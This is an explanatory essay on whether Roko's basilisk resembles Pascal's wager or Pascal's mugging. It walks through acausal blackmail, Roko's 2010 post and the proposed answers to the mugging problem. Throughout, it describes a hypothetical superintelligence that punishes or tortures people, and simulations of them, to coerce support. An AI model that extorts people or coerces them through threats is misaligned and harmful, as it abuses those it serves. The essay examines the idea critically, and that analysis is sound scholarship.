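# Is Roko's basilisk a version of Pascal's wager, or of Pascal's mugging?

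## What Pascal and Roko each argued

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who knew that it might one day exist and did not help to create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The later nickname refers to the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because on Roko's reasoning merely hearing the argument puts a person at risk. Critics often describe the basilisk as Pascal's wager with an AI in the place of God. Others call it a case of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky posed in 2007, in which a stake is finite but so large that it outweighs its tiny probability and determines the choice. Judging either comparison requires the original arguments, and the popular version of Roko's differs from what Roko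 wrote.

### Pascal's wager

The wager depends on expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a raffle ticket costs $2 and gives a 1 in 100 chance of winning $100. The expected value of the draw is 0.01 × $100 + 0.99 × $0 = $1. This is less than the ticket's price, so someone who goes by expected value alone won't buy it.

Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician who helped to found the theory of probability, applied this kind of reasoning to religious belief. The argument appears in the *Pensées*, a collection of notes that his editors published in 1670, eight years after his death. In modern terms it has five premises:

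1. God either exists or does not, and reason cannot settle which.
2. Everyone must live either as a believer or as an unbeliever. Refusing to bet amounts to betting against God.
3. If God exists, a believer gains an infinite good, namely eternal happiness. Every other outcome has a finite value.
4. The probability that God exists is greater than zero.
5. A rational person takes the option with the higher expected value.

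Pascal concluded that a rational person should live as a believer. In the calculation behind this conclusion, *p* is the probability that God exists, *c* is the worldly pleasures that a believer gives up, and *f* is the finite outcome for an unbeliever if God exists.

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Live as a believer | ∞ | −*c* |
| Live as an unbeliever | *f* | 0 |

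The expected value of living as a believer is *p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is infinite. For an unbeliever it is *p* × *f*, which is finite. Belief therefore wins by the same infinite margin whether *p* is one half or one in a billion. The wager is peculiar in that Pascal did not have to estimate how likely God is, as long as the probability was above zero. For somebody who is certain that God does not exist, the infinite prize drops out of the sum, belief is worth −*c*, and the argument gives them no reason to believe.

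A finite prize would make the probability matter again. If heaven were worth 1,000 times what the believer gives up, and unbelievers lost nothing, belief would be the better choice only for someone who put the chance of God's existence above about 1 in 1,000.

Many retellings add hell, so that the unbeliever faces an infinite loss instead of *f*. Pascal's calculation works without hell, because the infinite reward is enough to make belief the better bet. Pascal also foresaw the objection that people cannot believe at will. He advised them to act as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows.

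### What Roko took from Yudkowsky

Roko based his argument on two of Yudkowsky's proposals, one about the goals a powerful AI should have and the other about how a rational agent should make decisions.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. It was meant to let an AI act on human values without making the moral opinions of the day permanent. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki that has long been critical of LessWrong, Yudkowsky had called the idea obsolete as early as 2004, but people on LessWrong still discussed it as a current plan in 2010. Yudkowsky called an AI that reliably preserved human values "Friendly". His research organisation, then the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, existed to bring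 about such an AI.

The other proposal, timeless decision theory (TDT), is easiest to understand through the prisoner's dilemma. In the version on LessWrong's wiki page about the basilisk, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing.

An agent who follows causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, considers what its choice will cause and treats the other player's move as independent of its own. Defecting pays $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. So the agent defects, and two such agents get $1 each. This looks odd when the players are identical copies. Copies always make the same move, so they can only get $10 each or $1 each, yet causal reasoners still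 defect and get $1 each.

Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of every copy or accurate model of its decision process. A TDT agent playing against its copy knows that if it cooperates, the copy will too, so it cooperates and gets the $10. The players don't need to make a contract or exchange messages. Their choices are linked because they decide in the same way, so the link holds even if one lives centuries after the other. The theory was unfinished, however. In his long paper on it, Yudkowsky put off formally stating the algorithm, as RationalWiki points out.

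### How a later agent could threaten an earlier one

If agents living at different times can cooperate, perhaps one can also threaten the other. In the example on LessWrong, Alice knows the exact source code of Bob, an agent who will exist later. Bob wants Alice to leave him a large sum of money. He is programmed to do things she likes if she left it, and things she dislikes if she did not.

To see what each kind of Bob would do, suppose that the money is worth 10 units to either Alice or Bob, that being punished by Bob would leave Alice 100 units worse off, and that punishing her would leave Bob 5 units worse off.

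In the first case, Bob reasons causally. By the time he exists, Alice has either left the money or kept it, and nothing he does can change that. He would lose 5 by punishing her and gain nothing, so he won't do it. Alice can read this in his source code, so she knows he can't credibly threaten her, and she keeps her money.

A Bob who follows TDT reasons differently. He notices that Alice, in working out what he will do, has in effect run a copy of him in her head. His decision settles what that copy does, just as it would in a prisoner's dilemma against himself. He therefore compares two policies:

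- If he never punishes, the Bob in Alice's head never punishes either. Alice keeps the money and Bob gets 0.
- If he punishes non-payers, Alice foresees a loss of 100 for keeping the money against a loss of 10 for handing it over. She pays. Bob gets 10, and he never has to spend the 5.

The second policy is better for Bob, so he adopts it, and Alice pays him even though he has not been born yet. This is called acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts the threatener, with no message or causal contact between them. Roko did not invent the idea, which RationalWiki traces to a March 2010 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, who was reporting on a workshop where Yudkowsky had discussed it.

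LessWrong says only that Bob can "seemingly" blackmail Alice. The example assumes that Alice has a perfect copy of Bob's code, is certain that he will exist, and gives in to the threat. If she were known to refuse all threats, Bob would gain nothing from his second policy and lose 5.

### Roko's post

Roko put a benevolent superintelligence in Bob's place and the donors of 2010 in Alice's. He did this in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", posted on 23 July 2010. The day before, in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), he had complained that people who give heavily to unusual causes lose status among those around them; this was the burden. The cause he had in mind was reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future.

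In the new post, Roko raised a worse possibility for the same donors. In his scenario, a "positive singularity" occurs, in which AI surpasses humanity and goes on acting in humanity's interests, and a single superintelligent system, a "singleton", ends up in charge. This system, Roko wrote, "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to the cause. The prospect of punishment would push people to give more, making a good outcome more likely. Roko thought an AI built on CEV might do this if it could reason acausally.

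Laid out in the same way as Pascal's, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligent AI that pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition may one day exist.
2. People die every day whom this AI would have saved. It would therefore prefer to have come into existence as early, and with as high a probability, as possible.
3. People alive now can help by giving money to reduce existential risk.
4. If the AI reasons as a TDT agent does, a policy of punishing those who gave too little can influence people now, provided that they foresee the policy.
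5. An AI that adds up benefits and harms across everybody would adopt the policy if the lives saved outweighed the suffering of the people it punished.
6. The AI may therefore punish people who knew of the danger and held something back.
7. An AI that does this to people is one that humanity should not want.

Roko's conclusion was that nobody should build an AI of this kind.

The AI's cruelty is supposed to follow from its benevolence. According to RationalWiki, more than 150,000 people die each day. If a policy of punishing a thousand ungenerous donors made the AI arrive a day sooner, a crude utilitarian calculation would weigh a thousand ruined lives against 150,000 saved. Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

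Roko's choice of victims follows from how acausal threats work. People who have never heard of existential risk cannot foresee the policy, so it cannot change what they do, and punishing them would serve no purpose. Roko expected them to enjoy a world of "fun and plenty". The danger fell on people who already cared about the problem, and he guessed that the least generous half of them might suffer. But his own threshold of 100% of disposable income would have made nearly every donor who knew of the risk a target, since he had written the day before that he knew of nobody who gave even 99.5% to any charity.

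In Roko's argument, the people most at risk were those who had thought about it. Alice is open to blackmail because she models Bob, and somebody who has worked through Roko's reasoning has a better chance of modelling the AI. A donor who gave more out of fear would be showing that the threat worked. Roko accepted this and wrote that giving for this reason made the AI "even more likely to want to punish you". He also mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute had worried about the scenario so much that they had nightmares.

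If the donors had died before the AI arrived, it would create simulations of them, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulated person for it. RationalWiki rightly observes that this would frighten only people who regard a simulation of themselves as themselves, a view that Yudkowsky and many LessWrong readers held. Rejecting that view would not remove the threat for a donor who expected to live to see the AI.

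Roko offered donors a way out, the "Quantum Billionaire Trick" of the title. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which every physically possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. On that view, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko argued that if the buyer has firmly committed to giving all the winnings to AI research, the ticket fulfils the donor's side of the bargain for the price of a small bet. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

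His advice to the people designing the AI was different, and popular accounts mostly leave it out. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, recovered an exchange from the comments under the post. A commenter named Gerard had objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring the Singularity Institute a mob with pitchforks than donations. "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks," Roko replied. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that could not use "negative incentives" on people working to reduce existential risk.

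Bensinger attributes the usual misreading to a logical slip. Roko claimed that if people build this sort of AI, it will torture those who did not donate. Most retellings have him add that the AI is coming and conclude that everyone had better donate. He instead concluded that nobody should build the AI, because the torture would be intolerable. Bensinger is right about Roko's conclusion, but he makes the post sound tidier than it was. Roko argued against the design while also telling worried donors how to satisfy the AI cheaply in case somebody built it anyway.

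Some months after his post, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas behind it, because of the harm that a moment's carelessness with them could do, even after multiplying by a small probability. He added that the probability was not very small: "More like 1/500 type numbers here".

Yudkowsky rejected Roko's argument and answered him angrily in a comment that Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) dates to 24 July 2010. According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and its whole discussion within four hours. He then banned the subject from LessWrong for more than five years.

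## Does the basilisk have the structure of Pascal's wager?

While LessWrong's ban lasted, most explanations of the basilisk came from outside websites, several of which presented it as an updated Pascal's wager. RationalWiki described it as "a futurist version of Pascal's wager", though by March 2021 its editors had softened this to say that it "resembles" one. Sumit Paul-Choudhury drew the same parallel in a 2019 BBC Future article about the future of religion. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, said, "Both bets assume a vengeful Almighty".

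These comparisons concern a popular version of the basilisk, in which a powerful AI is coming and anyone who hears of it had better help build it. Helping takes an amount *c* of money or effort, whether or not the AI ever exists. Someone who refuses loses nothing if the AI never exists, but suffers a harm *H* if it does. If *p* is the probability that the AI exists and inflicts this harm, helping is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. In The Conversation's version, the AI might punish people for eternity. That makes *H* infinite, so *p* × *H* is infinite for any *p* above zero, and a person should help however unlikely the AI is.

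Unlike Pascal's wager, the popular version of the basilisk offers no heaven, since helpers gain only their safety. This hardly affects the logic, because one infinite outcome, whether a gain or a loss, is enough to decide the choice.

### Religious form and logical form

Much of the comparison's appeal comes from religious parallels and has little to do with expected value. In the basilisk story, an all-powerful being judges the dead, recreates them and sends some to a kind of hell. RationalWiki recommends reading "artificial intelligence" as "God" and "acausal trade" as "prayer".

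The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied this likeness most closely. In a conference abstract, *Don't read this post*, Singler (2016) wrote that her paper would "not debate the logic, or validity" of the thought experiment. She wanted to examine how communities such as LessWrong draw a moral boundary between the religious and the secular. In the published version, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, she traced the basilisk's debt to older religious arguments. She also treated the expectation of a superintelligence with a will of its own as "implicit religion", meaning a commitment that takes a religious form among people who do not think of it as religion. This interested her because these communities deride religion and hold up human rationality as its opposite.

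Singler could be right about all of this even if Roko's reasoning had nothing in common with Pascal's. Conversely, someone who bought a $5 pill because it had a tiny chance of preventing infinite pain would be reasoning as Pascal did, with no god or afterlife involved. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, a blog post about the basilisk, raises the question of whether the basilisk is just Pascal's wager for technologists, then turns to Singler's remark that the story is an example of implicit religion. Her remark concerns the story's form, so it can't settle whether the logic is the same.

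### Bensinger's reply

In his 2015 reply, Bensinger objected that the critics had turned Roko's warning against building the AI into advice to obey it. He explained that someone who asserts "if P, then Q" may accept P and infer Q, but may also reject Q and infer that P is false, or take no view on either. Similarly, an engineer who warns that a planned bridge will collapse is arguing against building it.

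Strictly, Roko did not reject Q either, because he never argued that the punishment would not happen. His warning becomes a wager once somebody adds that the AI will arrive whatever anyone does, and that obeying is the least demanding way to stay safe.

As examples of the misreading, Bensinger cited the website Outer Places, which said Roko wanted everyone to appease an omnipotent AI because the consequences of defying it would be so terrible, and Business Insider, which concluded that people had better help the robots. He also objected to RationalWiki's wording at the time, which described the basilisk as "an argument used" to win people over to ideas about the singularity, or even to get them to donate. According to Bensinger, nobody making this charge had ever cited a case of someone using Roko's argument that way. He suspected that websites had copied the claim from one another until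 it looked established. The charge mattered to him because trying to extort money with a bad argument is much worse than owning a blog where someone once posted one.

In 2014 David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that LessWrong's users were "freaked out" by the basilisk, without establishing how many of them, if any, believed in it. Bensinger also replied that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, both as a reason to oppose work on AI safety and as a reason to support it. He blamed much of the confusion on LessWrong's moderators, whose ban had kept members from explaining their views. He asked critics not to mock the underlying question of how a rational agent should choose when others can predict its choice, because philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about it. He called Roko's post an "unsuccessful but imaginative stab" at showing where theories of rationality diverge.

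Bensinger showed that the critics had offered no evidence of the fundraising, but he didn't show that it never happened. RationalWiki's 2021 text no longer contains the phrase "an argument used", although it still presents the basilisk as a reason to accept singularitarian ideas or pay for their development. The popular version also has at least one sincere adherent, who opened the LessWrong thread *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal…* and thought the danger of a terrible outcome was "drastically reduced by doing what the basilisk wants". So the popular version is worth testing, even though Roko didn't write it.

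### Which differences matter

| | Pascal's wager | Popular basilisk | Roko's own argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | Infinite | Often infinite (eternal punishment) | A "living hell" of no stated length |
| Probability | Anything above zero will do | Often taken as certain, or as beside the point | About 1 in 500, by Roko's later estimate |
| Does ignorance protect people? | No, everyone has to bet | Yes, in most tellings | Yes |
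| Does the punisher gain by punishing? | No | Yes, if fear makes people help | Yes, if fear makes donors give more |
| Does the chooser affect whether the punisher exists? | No | Slightly, by helping or refusing | Yes, through the choice of which AI to build |
| Conclusion | Live as a believer | Help to build the AI | Do not build an AI of this kind |

Someone who has already heard the argument faces the same calculation whether or not ignorance protects other people. But that protection does change how they should treat everybody else. Someone who finds the basilisk persuasive has a reason to keep quiet about it, unlike someone persuaded by Pascal, who has a reason to spread the word. Yudkowsky later gave this as his reason for yelling at Roko. In a comment that Bensinger quotes, he wrote that he was shocked that a person who believed he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture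 people had promptly posted it on the public internet.

The probability of punishment depends partly on whether the punisher gains from it. Pascal could leave God's motives out of his calculation, but the AI punishes only because the threat is supposed to work. Anything that makes the threat less effective therefore makes the punishment less likely, and many rationalists argue that refusing to give in does this. LessWrong's wiki page adds that carrying out such a threat would require a great deal of shared information and trust between the agents, and that these seem to be missing here.

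The biggest difference is that people can affect whether the AI exists. Pascal's bettor cannot change the odds that there is a God, but if everybody refused to build the AI, there would be nothing to punish them. One commenter in the LessWrong thread compared the popular version to a prisoner's dilemma between people, in which each person helps for fear that others will build the AI anyway. The commenter found this "somewhat silly". That dilemma would arise only if people first agreed that any AI they built would punish those who hadn't helped, and it is hard to see why they would all choose such a menacing goal.

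A single person might answer that their own influence is negligible, so they can treat the AI's probability as fixed, as Pascal did with God's. This brings back the wager but weakens the threat, because an AI has little reason to threaten somebody who can hardly affect its chances of existing. The person who opened the thread replied that an AI with a whole universe to gain might care about tiny changes in those chances. If so, a fixed probability is a fair approximation for one individual, but a poor one for a government or large laboratory deciding whether to build the AI.

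Roko's main argument was about changing the AI's design. Pascal had no equivalent option, since nobody can choose what sort of God there will be, so the argument is not a version of the wager. The popular version of the basilisk is much closer, especially when the punishment is eternal and the AI is certain to be built. The part of Roko's post closest to a wager is the lottery ticket, a small payment meant to avoid a terrible harm.

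The basilisk can also be compared with Pascal's wager by checking whether the standard objections to the wager apply to it. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* lists four: people cannot force themselves to believe, believing for the sake of a benefit is morally dubious, infinite value may make no sense, and there are many possible gods. The objection about belief does not apply to the basilisk, because the AI wants money or work, which a doubter can also provide. The objection about infinity applies only if the punishment is endless. The moral objection becomes more serious, because complying with the basilisk means helping to create a torturer. The many-gods objection applies to both arguments, but in different ways.

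### Rival gods and rival AIs

According to the many-gods objection, rival gods could reward and punish opposite choices, so the threats offset one another. Against Pascal, the objection works however improbable the rival god is. Suppose there might be a second god who gives eternal happiness only to people who refuse to believe for gain. Living as an unbeliever then also has infinite expected value, and comparing two infinite values gives no reason to choose either life. Pascal's defenders can add a rule that favours the likelier of two infinite rewards, but then they have to estimate how likely each god is, which the wager was supposed to make unnecessary.

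Rival AIs are also easy to invent. A participant in the LessWrong thread imagined AI A, which wants people's help, and AI B, which hates A and tortures anyone who helped A. In Roth's (2022) short story *Roko's Wager*, the basilisk itself takes revenge on the people who created it, for bringing it into a "world of boredom and pain".

Roko's donors were in danger for doing too little to save the world, but at least one real person has feared being punished for trying to save it. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a group known as the Zizians, was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. LaSota had written on her blog that she came to expect to be tortured by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" until the end of the universe if she persisted in trying to save the world.

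When the harm is finite, the outcome depends on how likely each threat is. Let *p* be the chance that refusing brings punishment, *q* the chance that complying brings punishment from a rival agent, *H* the harm in either case, and *c* the cost of complying. The expected loss from refusing is *pH*, and the expected loss from complying is *qH* + *c*. Complying therefore pays only if

(*p* − *q*)*H* > *c*.

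Suppose that *H* is 10¹² units, *c* is 1,000 units and *p* is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

| Chance of punishment by a rival | (*p* − *q*)*H* | Net effect of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 | 1,000,000 | Gain of 999,000 | Comply |
| *q* = *p* | 0 | Loss of 1,000 | Refuse |
| *q* = 1.01*p* | −10,000 | Loss of 11,000 | Refuse |

If no rival AI would punish people for complying with the basilisk, complying seems well worth the sacrifice. But if a rival's punishment is 1% more likely than the basilisk's, complying is a mistake even when it requires no sacrifice.

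However, refusing is justified only if *q* is at least 99.9% of *p*, because complying breaks even when *p* − *q* equals *c*/*H*, which is one in a billion here. Even at 99%, (*p* − *q*)*H* is 10,000, which is ten times *c*, so the person should comply. A larger stake raises the threshold further. If *H* were 10¹⁵, *q* would have to be at least 99.9999% of *p*.

The objection affects Roko's own argument only indirectly. A rival AI that tortures donors does nothing to justify the cruelty of the benevolent AI design that Roko opposed. But if the two threats offset each other, donors will ignore both, and the benevolent AI will have nothing to gain from a policy of punishing them.

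### Do the two threats really offset?

The participant who imagined the rival AIs argued that people have no idea what a future superintelligence would want from them. If someone really is that ignorant, they have no more reason to think *p* is larger than *q* than to think the reverse. The expected difference between them is then zero, and the burden of complying makes refusing the better choice.

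The person who opened the thread replied that uncertainty does not make the probabilities cancel. An AI that wants to exist is simple and predictable, while one that tortures people for obeying another AI is more complicated and so presumably less likely. More people have also heard of the ordinary basilisk, so its threat can influence more people. And people can predict some things about a superior mind without fully understanding it, just as someone who can't foresee a top chess program's moves can still expect it to value a queen above a pawn.

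The other participant replied that an AI's fame among humans has very little to do with which AI comes to exist. Anything that makes one AI more likely makes its competitors less likely, which gives them a motive to punish the people who helped it. On this account, AI B needs only the same wish to exist that A has, not an unusual hatred of A. Giving in to the AIs most inclined to extortion would also encourage others to make threats.

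The existence of competing AIs does not guarantee that their threats cancel out. Suppose A and B are equally likely and each punishes everyone who failed to help it. Someone who helps neither is in danger from both, while someone who helps A is in danger only from B, so helping A still halves the risk. The threats cancel out only if B punishes A's helpers more harshly than people who helped neither. B might do this, since A's helpers did more to hurt its chances.

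The commenter who made the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma thought that the answer depends on whether anyone builds the AI. For an AI that is only an abstract possibility, the commenter considered the problem "closely analogous to Pascal's wager (not mugging)". There are endless possible beings with every sort of demand, and a person who took them all into account would go on living as before. The commenter agreed that this answer fails for an AI that people expect to exist. Its makers' aims and methods are then some evidence of what it would want, and there is no reason for *p* and *q* to match exactly. But it is doubtful that anyone could tell from this evidence which is larger. With the numbers above, a person who complies is relying on a difference of more than one in a billion between two guesses.

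## Is the basilisk a case of Pascal's mugging?

If the AI's punishment is finite, the basilisk is not strictly a Pascal's wager, and Pascal's mugging may be the better comparison. Yudkowsky introduced the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 19 October 2007.

### How the mugging works

Yudkowsky started from Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of this principle, treats each hypothesis as a computer program. A program *n* bits long gets a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) of about 2⁻ⁿ. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million, and each additional bit halves that probability.

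Only the length of the program counts, not how long it runs or how much memory it uses, and a very short program can describe a very large world. Yudkowsky showed this with Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which one arrow means exponentiation and each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall
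- 3↑↑↑↑3 (3^^^^3 on a keyboard) = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3)

Writing out even the third of these in ordinary digits would take far more material than the known universe contains.

In the puzzle, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. His story is less likely than it sounds, since a full description of it has to include an outer universe with vast computing power and a man on the street who is in contact with it. But that description hardly gets longer as the number of victims rises.

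The arithmetic is easier to follow with smaller numbers. Suppose that the stranger threatens 10⁴⁰⁰ people, and that his whole story takes 1,000 bits to specify. Its prior probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If paying would save the victims, the expected number of deaths from refusing is

10⁻³⁰¹ × 10⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁹.

Someone who goes by expected value should hand over the five dollars, and everything else they own if he asks for it. More scepticism helps only until the stranger raises the stake. If the story took 1,329 bits to specify, its probability would be about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ and the expected deaths would fall to about one, but the stranger could then threaten 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ people. Specifying the exponent 4,000 takes only three or four more bits than specifying 400, so the probability falls by a factor of 16 at most, while the stake grows by a factor of 10³⁶⁰⁰.

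### Why rival threats do not cancel

Yudkowsky thought the many-gods objection defeats the original wager because all the payoffs are infinite, which makes it easy to argue that they cancel: "Infinities, being featureless and blank, are all the same size."

Huge finite numbers do not cancel so easily. The stranger might instead kill his victims only if he *is* paid, but by the (*p* − *q*)*H* test, that possibility offsets the threat only if the two probabilities match almost perfectly. In the example above, they would have to agree to about 99 significant digits if five dollars counts for as much as one life.

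A commenter under the post asked why keeping the money should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance. A third objected that someone who opens with an outrageous, profitable story isn't an ordinary speaker. That is a good reason to think the deaths are almost equally likely whether or not one pays, but a poor reason to think the two probabilities match to the 99th digit. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky added that even if they had matched beforehand, hearing the stranger say one thing rather than the other would make them differ. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* says that exact cancelling would be "suspiciously convenient" even when the values are infinite.

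### A problem for AI design

Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than give the stranger five dollars. He worried about an AI that would let a tiny chance of enormous harm decide its actions. A person can dismiss the threat as absurd, but an AI has no separate common sense to check its own code. If a philosopher tried the mugging on such an AI as a joke, a tiny chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths would outweigh the fate of the Earth in its calculation.

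He could not say what rule a sane mind follows instead. If people penalised hypotheses that need a lot of computation, which was one candidate, they should also suspect that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies. He had discussed a variant of the puzzle with three colleagues in 2006 but still had no satisfactory answer, and he invited philosophers to find one.

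One of those colleagues, the mathematician Peter de Blanc, soon showed that the problem arises even without a threat. His paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with what it has seen. Those probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. De Blanc built a series of hypotheses whose payoffs grow faster than any computable function, and so faster than the probabilities can shrink. If the agent's utility function, its numerical measure of how good outcomes are, is computable and has no upper or lower limit, infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum are at least 1 in size. The sum therefore never settles on a value for any action, and the agent cannot rank paying the mugger above refusing. In a follow-up, *Convergence of Expected Utility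 for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc suggested that bounding utility may be the simplest fix.

Philosophers mostly know the puzzle from Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep any promise at 10⁻¹⁶. After hearing this figure, the mugger offers him 10¹⁸ extra happy days for his wallet, which is worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. He has been having doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that the magic powers are "strictly finite".

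Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's number was too small to cause the problem. He would give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers, so the offer's expected value is less than a day. He thought only numbers built by exponentiating at least twice, such as a googolplex (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰), are reliably large enough to outweigh a penalty for complexity.

### What each way of refusing costs

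Most people agree that Pascal should keep his wallet. The difficulty is finding a rule that says so without saying something worse elsewhere. All four of the best-known proposals handle the threat against 10⁴⁰⁰ people:

| Rule | Expected lives lost by refusing |
|---|---|
| Plain expected value | 10⁹⁹ |
| No outcome counts for more than 10²⁰ lives | 10⁻²⁸¹ |
| Ignore probabilities below one in a billion | 0 |
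| Divide the probability by the number of people affected | 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| Shrink estimates that have little evidence behind them | 10⁻⁹⁹ |

If utility is bounded, so that value has a ceiling and a floor, the mugger can't keep raising the stake. But the limit has to be low enough. With a limit of 10³⁵⁰ lives, the expected loss would still be 10⁴⁹ lives. Any limit also makes good deeds matter less as the total value approaches it. For example, if *n* happy lives are worth *Bn*/(*B* + *n*), which never exceeds *B*, then in a universe that already contains 100*B* happy lives, one more counts for about a ten-thousandth of the first. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty could not become trivial because a lot of great things once happened in remote galaxies. They are even more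 doubtful about a floor, which is needed to block a threat, because further years of a bad life don't seem to get any less bad. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that if the value of the world is the sum of people's well-being, bounded theories can favour a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some.

Some philosophers would ignore tiny probabilities altogether. Bradley Monton, a recent defender of this view, calls it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that very small probabilities should count as zero. What it recommends depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a probability below the cutoff. A person who listed them separately would ignore them all, even though the chance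 as a whole looks well worth having. Beckstead and Thomas offer a repaired version that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. Kosonen finds that such views also face a money pump, in which a person accepts a series of trades that together guarantee a loss.

The cutoff is also hard to set. MattAlexander's *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025), a LessWrong post comparing nine answers to the puzzle, reports Kaj Sotala's suggestion to ignore any event that a person should expect to happen less than once in their lifetime. MattAlexander replies that a bet which never pays off for one person may pay off over many generations of people making it. The post also cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that uncertainty about how much value the world contains regardless of our choices can make it permissible to ignore long shots, perhaps those below about one in a billion,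 though that permission isn't itself a reason to ignore them.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed what is called a leverage penalty, in which a hypothesis should be less likely the more people it would let someone affect. Among 10⁴⁰⁰ people, only a handful can decide the fate of the rest, so a person should start with odds of around 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ of being one of them. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number.

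In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objected that such a person could never learn that they *were* in that position. He imagined a mugger who offers to save a googolplex lives and tears open the sky to prove his powers. Overcoming odds of one in a googolplex takes about a googol bits of evidence, far more than a human brain could receive, so the victim still refuses. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. The victim has to reject those too, because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

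A milder version lets evidence raise the probability of the mugger's story. If the torn sky is a billion times likelier on his story than otherwise, the expected benefit of paying rises to a billion lives, whatever number he names. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious", because the victim pays while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. He still concluded that combining a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty was the best idea he had. He first called the problem semi-open, then edited this to "wide-open".

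**Discounting poorly supported estimates.** Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed this in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011). An estimate is a piece of evidence, to be combined with what someone already believed about how much good such actions do. In a simple version with bell curves, the prior belief is centred on zero with a spread *s*, and an estimate *X* has a typical error *e*. The adjusted value is then

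*X* × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If *s* is one life, and *X* and *e* are both 10⁹⁹, the result is about 10⁻⁹⁹ lives. A larger claim therefore counts for less when its error is equally large.

This is a sensible way to compare charities, but it defeats the mugger mainly because the bell curve makes enormous effects almost impossible from the start. The puzzle arose from a prior based on complexity, which does not do this. MattAlexander raises the more practical objection that people who discount whatever they can't get good evidence about will systematically neglect some risks that will affect them anyway.

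A commenter under the same post proposed a tenth answer, Kelly betting, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over repeated bets. A Kelly bettor never stakes a larger share of their wealth than their probability of winning, so they would offer Bostrom's mugger almost nothing. But this answer doesn't help against the basilisk, because the basilisk is a threat and, as another commenter pointed out, the rule fails against threats. A Kelly bettor treats near-total ruin as catastrophic, so they would give up 90% of their wealth to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing practically all of it.

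### Why no answer is free

Beckstead and Thomas argue that these drawbacks are unavoidable. In their example, a dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the man's ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

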